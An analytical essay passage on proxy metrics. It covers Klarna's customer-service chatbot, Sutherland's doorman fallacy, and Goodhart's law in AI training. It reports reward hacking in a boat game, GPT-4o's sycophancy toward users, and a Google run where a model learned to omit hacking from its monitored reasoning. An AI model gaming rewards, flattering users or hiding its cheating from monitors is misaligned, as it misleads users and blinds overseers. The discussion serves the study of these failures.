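Hiring human agents was not a retreat from AI, although newspapers reported it as one. Within days Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the chatbot was taking on more work, and that it now did the work of about 800 people and handled two-thirds of customer service chats. The new human agents were for more demanding conversations, which Klarna had previously outsourced. CXM (2025) reported that by November 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million.

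Siemiatkowski also says that Klarna laid nobody off. He told a podcast in early 2026 that the people the chatbot displaced worked for outside contractors and moved on to other clients. CX Dive, which reported the interview, says Klarna now recruits some agents from among its own customers, who log in and work when they like. Siemiatkowski said satisfaction with these agents was "through the roof" and described human contact as a "VIP experience". Most customers will get the chatbot because it is cheap. This puts Sutherland's distinction into practice by keeping a person available for those who want one.

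Klarna told Kantrowitz that the chatbot gets the same satisfaction scores as human agents, settles a chat in two minutes instead of 11, and leads to 25% fewer repeat enquiries. The fall in repeat enquiries is the most persuasive figure, because a customer with an unsolved problem usually comes back. The satisfaction scores are weaker evidence, because the bot gets simple questions, such as whether a payment has gone through, while people get the disputes. Equal scores on easier work may mean that the bot does worse than people would have done with the same questions. All the figures come from Klarna, which was selling its shares to the public that year and had told investors a good deal about its use of AI.

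Klarna's more recent reports show no retreat from AI and no sharp fall in costs. Klarna (2026) reported spending $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier. The value of purchases rose by 18% and the number of customers by 8%, so spending per customer rose by about 5%. The spending figure covers more than customer service, so it doesn't show how much the extra human agents cost. In November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced another AI product, a personal assistant that customers can use through WhatsApp and iMessage.

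### Evidence beyond single firms

The best-known study of AI in customer service looked at staff who kept their jobs and got an AI assistant. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed more than 5,000 support agents and found in 2023 that the assistant raised their productivity by 14% on average, according to Fortune (2026). Petridis reports that the least skilled fifth of agents handled about 35% more chats an hour, while the rate for the most skilled hardly changed. New staff took about two months to reach the standard expected after six. Petridis also reports that agents solved slightly more problems, fewer customers demanded a manager, and fewer agents quit.

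Lipnickas and Petridis both recommend pairing AI with people, and the study gives them some support. But it also raises a problem for the doorman fallacy. Sutherland's argument treats knowledge that doesn't appear in a job description as something a firm loses when it automates, yet the assistant captured part of what experienced agents knew and passed it to beginners. The study doesn't show what happens when those agents leave and the software has nobody new to learn from. The result is also old by AI standards, and today's systems can do much more without a person.

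The notes to Sutherland's podcast interview, Farnam Street's *How to Think Like a World-Class Marketer*, summarise his view that a call centre is a firm's best source of intelligence, and that a firm which automates it can no longer learn from its customers. That seems too strong. A chatbot keeps a written record of every complaint, and a firm could learn more from those records than it did from busy phone staff, provided someone reads them.

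Employment figures suggest that many firms have decided they can manage with fewer people. Revelio Labs found that the number of call centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, the number was lower than a year earlier only eight times, all in the last two years, and the latest fall was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs used to grow in line with other office work. Since ChatGPT appeared, they have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing, so a general slowdown probably doesn't explain the change. AI is the obvious candidate, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it is the cause.

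The decline is not universal. Outsourcing companies in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, though that number includes information technology and other office services, and they are still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). One economist suggested to Fortune that AI translation makes it easier to hire workers in other countries, which would help places like the Philippines even if the world total falls.

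The world total hasn't started to recover, as it should have if most companies that automated were regretting it and rehiring. But the figures don't measure whether service got worse. Sutherland could reply that thousands of firms are making the same mistake at once because they see the wages they save and overlook the customers they lose.

### Why reversals make the news

Surveys disagree about how often firms rehire after cutting jobs because of AI. Petridis cites the recruitment company Robert Half, which found that 32% of American hiring managers who had cut jobs mainly because of AI later refilled the same or similar ones. He also cites a survey by Careerminds, another workforce firm, in which most companies refilled at least a quarter of the jobs they had cut. About a third rehired for between a quarter and a half of those jobs, and another 35.6% for more than half. Both companies work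 in the employment industry, and neither result measures what customers thought.

News stories are a worse guide than either survey because the press is more likely to report a reversal than an uneventful success. A union has good reason to publicise a bank's apology, but firms rarely announce that a chatbot is still working. Suppose 100 firms replace staff with AI and 32 of them rehire. If the press covers half of the reversals and one in 20 of the other firms, readers will see 16 stories about reversals and three or four about firms that didn't reverse. More than 80% of the stories will be about reversals, although about two-thirds of the firms never reversed.

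Reporters also disagree about how to classify IBM's case. Information Age lists the company among the firms that replaced staff with AI and then rehired them. Petridis, who is looking for examples of the doorman fallacy, calls it a partial success, because IBM's AI assistant still answers the routine questions and the company hired people to handle the rest.

The bias can also run the other way. A firm whose customers gradually leave without complaining has nothing to announce, and may not know it has a problem. The 68% of managers who didn't rehire must include some who were right and some who were wrong but never found out. Klarna, with 120 million customers, could check for this more easily than almost any other firm, by sending a random share of them to a person instead of the bot and comparing what the two groups spend.

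## AI systems that optimise a proxy

Sutherland himself has compared marketing with AI, though only in passing. He told Thought Economics that the "alignment problem", a familiar idea in algorithm design, "also applies in marketing". He gave the example of car engineers, who put their effort into parts such as the suspension, which most buyers never think about. David Ogilvy, who founded Sutherland's agency, once advertised a Rolls-Royce with the line that the loudest sound at 60 miles an hour was the ticking of the electric clock. The engineers were annoyed with Ogilvy for ignoring their work and criticising the clock.

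AI researchers use "alignment" differently, to mean that an AI system does what its designers, its users and other people affected by it want. Sutherland describes engineers and buyers who care about different things, not a system that pursues the wrong goal. The Rolls-Royce is an odd example even of this difference, because a buyer impressed by the clock is really impressed by how quiet the engineers made the car.

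Sutherland comes closer to the researchers' meaning later in the interview, when he talks about his legacy and hopes that people will occasionally ask whether they are "optimising to a numerical metric rather than an emotional metric". That question is about proxies, as is much alignment research. But he doesn't connect it with algorithms, and an emotional metric, such as a satisfaction score, can also mislead.

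### How a reward signal stands in for a goal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI scores a model's responses to a prompt, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets. The signals are proxies, because nobody has a formula for a good answer.

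*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a case of reward hacking in a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points, expecting points to reflect good racing. The system learned to circle targets that earned points and never finished the race.

This is gaming, much as when the waiter gave pizza vouchers to people already in the queue. Unlike the waiter, who needed a reason to go looking for a queue, the boat needed no motive, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If circling earns more points than racing, the system will end up circling.

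### When more of the proxy means less of the goal

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when omitting something from a proxy becomes harmful. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot receives a fixed proxy that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond a certain point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

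If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum, because the robot could otherwise reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

Suppose a call centre has ten units of effort to divide between speed, *s*, which it measures, and care, *c*, which it doesn't. The true value of the service is √*s* + √*c*, so each extra unit of effort spent on either one adds less value than the one before.

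| Speed (*s*) | Care (*c*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A manager who starts at *s* = 2 and pushes for speed improves the service at first. The best split is at *s* = 5, and by *s* = 8 the service is no better than at the start. The final unit of speed makes the service worse by 0.84, more than three times the gain from *s* = 2 to *s* = 5, because it uses up the last of the care. Measured speed rises throughout, so a manager who looks only at speed will see steady progress.

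Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is more alarming, because it gives conditions under which the loss has no limit, however the robot goes about its task. The first condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The call centre doesn't meet the second condition, because care can't fall below zero and the value never drops below 3.16.

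Optimising an incomplete proxy can even leave people better off. If speed matters three times as much, and the value is 3√*s* + √*c*, the call centre starts at 7.07, peaks at 10 and finishes at 9.49, so it goes too far but still ends well above where it started. Something similar may explain why the four-hour target in English emergency departments saved lives even though staff gamed it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that stronger optimisation of a proxy doesn't always harm the goal, and advises designers to test a proxy under the pressure they intend to put on it.

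A proxy can also fail because it rewards a step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a mathematical example to prove that even a small reward of this kind can cause severe misalignment. In a version of the example with invented numbers, an agent earns 100 points for reaching its goal, but then spends 1,000 steps earning nothing before it can try again. The designer adds 5 points for every step the agent spends at a useful stage along the way. An agent that stays at that stage averages 5 points a step, while one that goes on to the goal averages about 0.1.

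Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's most practical remedy is to keep changing the proxy. In the call centre, that would mean rewarding speed only until *s* = 5. They can guarantee an improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

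The GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had already admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

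This was mainly a problem of omission. The ratings were genuine, and OpenAI does want users to like the answers, but someone who clicks a button straight after reading advice can't yet know whether it was good. There was some gaming too, since flattery can earn a thumbs-up without making an answer more useful.

OpenAI had also given the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage, the sort of comparison that nobody ran on Sutherland's birthday card. The users seemed to like the model. Most of OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

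The episode is better evidence for Sutherland than most of his own stories, because OpenAI has admitted that it wrongly trusted its numbers over the doubts of experienced staff. It also shows a weakness in the usual answer to him, which is to run a trial. The trial may itself measure a poor proxy. A trial of the birthday card would count cancellations, which are close to what the company sending it cares about, but OpenAI's trial measured whether people liked the model over a short period.

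However, the testers' doubts were vague. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't report how often similar doubts have turned out to be unfounded, so the case doesn't show that a company should always trust them. OpenAI has since promised to block releases because of such judgements, even when user trials look good.

### Google's penalty for shortcuts

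Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. This check stops working if training teaches a model to leave the signs out. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning.

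During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, so that every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end. The number that went unmentioned would roughly quadruple, from 112 to about 459, while the number openly mentioned would fall only from 888 to 801. A developer who relied on the hacking words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though it had grown.

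This is gaming, and it fits Goodhart's original sentence unusually well. Talk of hacking was a fairly good guide to actual hacking until training put pressure on that talk. Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning, and the talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. However, one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

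### Metrics and incomplete contracts

Training a neural network means adjusting it to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly it is doing. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020), Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky argue that this turns a measure into a target by definition, so Goodhart's law becomes more relevant as AI spreads. They compare AI with the American bank Wells Fargo, which used the number of products it sold to each customer as a sign of a lasting relationship. Under intense pressure to sell more, staff opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent.

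Their argument relies on Strathern's wording of the law, so Dan Davies's objection applies to it. A program trained to win at chess has a measure as its target, but this causes no problem because winning is the goal. The comparison with Wells Fargo is fair only when the loss or reward is a proxy, as it is in one of their own examples. Some American states mark essays with software that checks features such as sentence length and vocabulary but can't judge creativity, so computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words gets good marks.

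Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, combining them with people's own accounts, and involving those the system affects. In April 2025, OpenAI already had several metrics and some expert opinions, but it gave the opinions too little weight.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare designing a reward function to writing a contract. An employer can't write a contract that covers every situation, because some situations are unforeseeable, some are too expensive to spell out, and some involve behaviour that no court could verify. Designers of reward functions face similar obstacles, so errors in those functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, which can produce far too many responses for anyone to specify the right reward for each in advance.

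Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply Holmström and Milgrom's work on bonuses to AI. The designers of a self-driving car can easily reward it for arriving quickly, but find it hard to reward consideration for other drivers. So they may do better to weaken the reward for speed, even though they can measure speed accurately. Unlike an employee on a flat wage, the car still needs at least a weak or unreliable reward for consideration.

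The researchers draw their comparisons from Goodhart and contract theory rather than from Sutherland. alexbaxter1 does cite him in *Cognitive capacity in the age of AI*, and blames the doorman fallacy partly on a habit of letting whatever is easy to measure stand for the whole. The essay then applies the idea to people who hand their thinking to AI, not to reward signals. It suggests that washing dishes gives the mind time to wander and form new ideas.

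### What people say and what they do

In his May 2026 talk, Sutherland said his concern about language models was "the language bit", according to PPC Land. He meant that what people say differs from what they do, a familiar problem in market research. He cited a survey in which 75% of consumers said they would pay more for a product that is kind to the environment, and put the real figure at about 8%.

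Language models learn from surveys, but also from sales figures, histories and many articles about the difference between words and behaviour, some by Sutherland. A model that learned only from surveys would get this difference wrong.

Recommendation systems learn from what people click on and watch. This behaviour is also a proxy for what people value, and not obviously a better one than what they say. Thomas and Uminsky report that YouTube took hours of viewing as a sign that people were happy with its videos. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, argues that this encouraged conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that the rest of the media is lying watch more YouTube.

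Sutherland has become less sceptical of AI in general. In July 2025 he told Future Commerce that it might be "enshrining groupthink". By May 2026 he had changed his mind about its abilities, because AI output had begun to include points he would never have thought of.

### Advertising in AI answers

Sutherland remains worried about who will pay for AI. In a livestream reported by PPC Land (2026), he predicted that advertising would pull AI answers away from users' interests, as he thinks it did with Google's search results. He said that someone who searched for a hotel in 2010 saw that hotel first, but now it appears about seventh, below firms that have outbid it. He calls the pressure for revenue "financial gravity", a phrase he credits to Eric Ries.

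When OpenAI confirmed in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised that "ads will not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". *Advertising Will Change AI* (dfewer, 2026) quotes further commitments to label advertisements clearly and not to optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. dfewer objects that these principles describe what OpenAI does now and don't bind it in future, and wants independent audits. Neither dfewer nor Sutherland offers evidence that advertisements have changed ChatGPT's answers. Sutherland expects the damage to come slowly, so he could still be right even if OpenAI is keeping its promise today.

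dfewer calls the influence of advertisers "a new kind of alignment problem", which is close to Sutherland's loose use of the term. It needn't involve omission or gaming. If a company sells the top answer to the highest bidder, it may be measuring exactly what its owners want, which is revenue. A better proxy won't help users if the company is serving someone else. Nor would a ban on advertisements guarantee honest answers, since GPT-4o's flattery came more than nine months before ChatGPT carried any.

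### Where people and AI systems differ

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example to show one limit of the comparison. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Someone then puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention it, because she knows that breaking it is wrong and that she might lose her job.

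People can therefore notice what a target leaves out and object, but they don't always do so. Wells Fargo's staff opened accounts that customers had never asked for and that staff could hardly have thought they wanted, and English ambulance services altered their own recorded response times. When managers threaten people's jobs over a target, people may neglect what it omits even if they know it matters.

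The robot's ignorance is also less typical of AI now, because language models learn from plenty of human writing about broken vases. The model in Google's training run described most of its hacks in its reasoning but still carried them out. The training penalised those descriptions, which removed a useful warning, much as managers lose warnings when they punish staff who report problems.

Training also applies far more pressure than most managers can. The waiter found one trick during one shift, whereas a training process can score enormous numbers of attempts and strengthen whatever works, so it is more likely to find a flaw in the proxy and exploit it fully. In the call centre example, staff might complain at *s* = 7 and persuade the manager to stop, but an AI system trained only for speed would carry on towards *s* = 10.

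AI companies can reverse some mistakes quickly. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, while the eye hospital in Bristol harmed patients over two years. But OpenAI first had to notice the problem, which its metrics hadn't revealed. In both organisations, people had chosen what to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy depends on people changing that choice in time, which becomes harder as the system gets faster.
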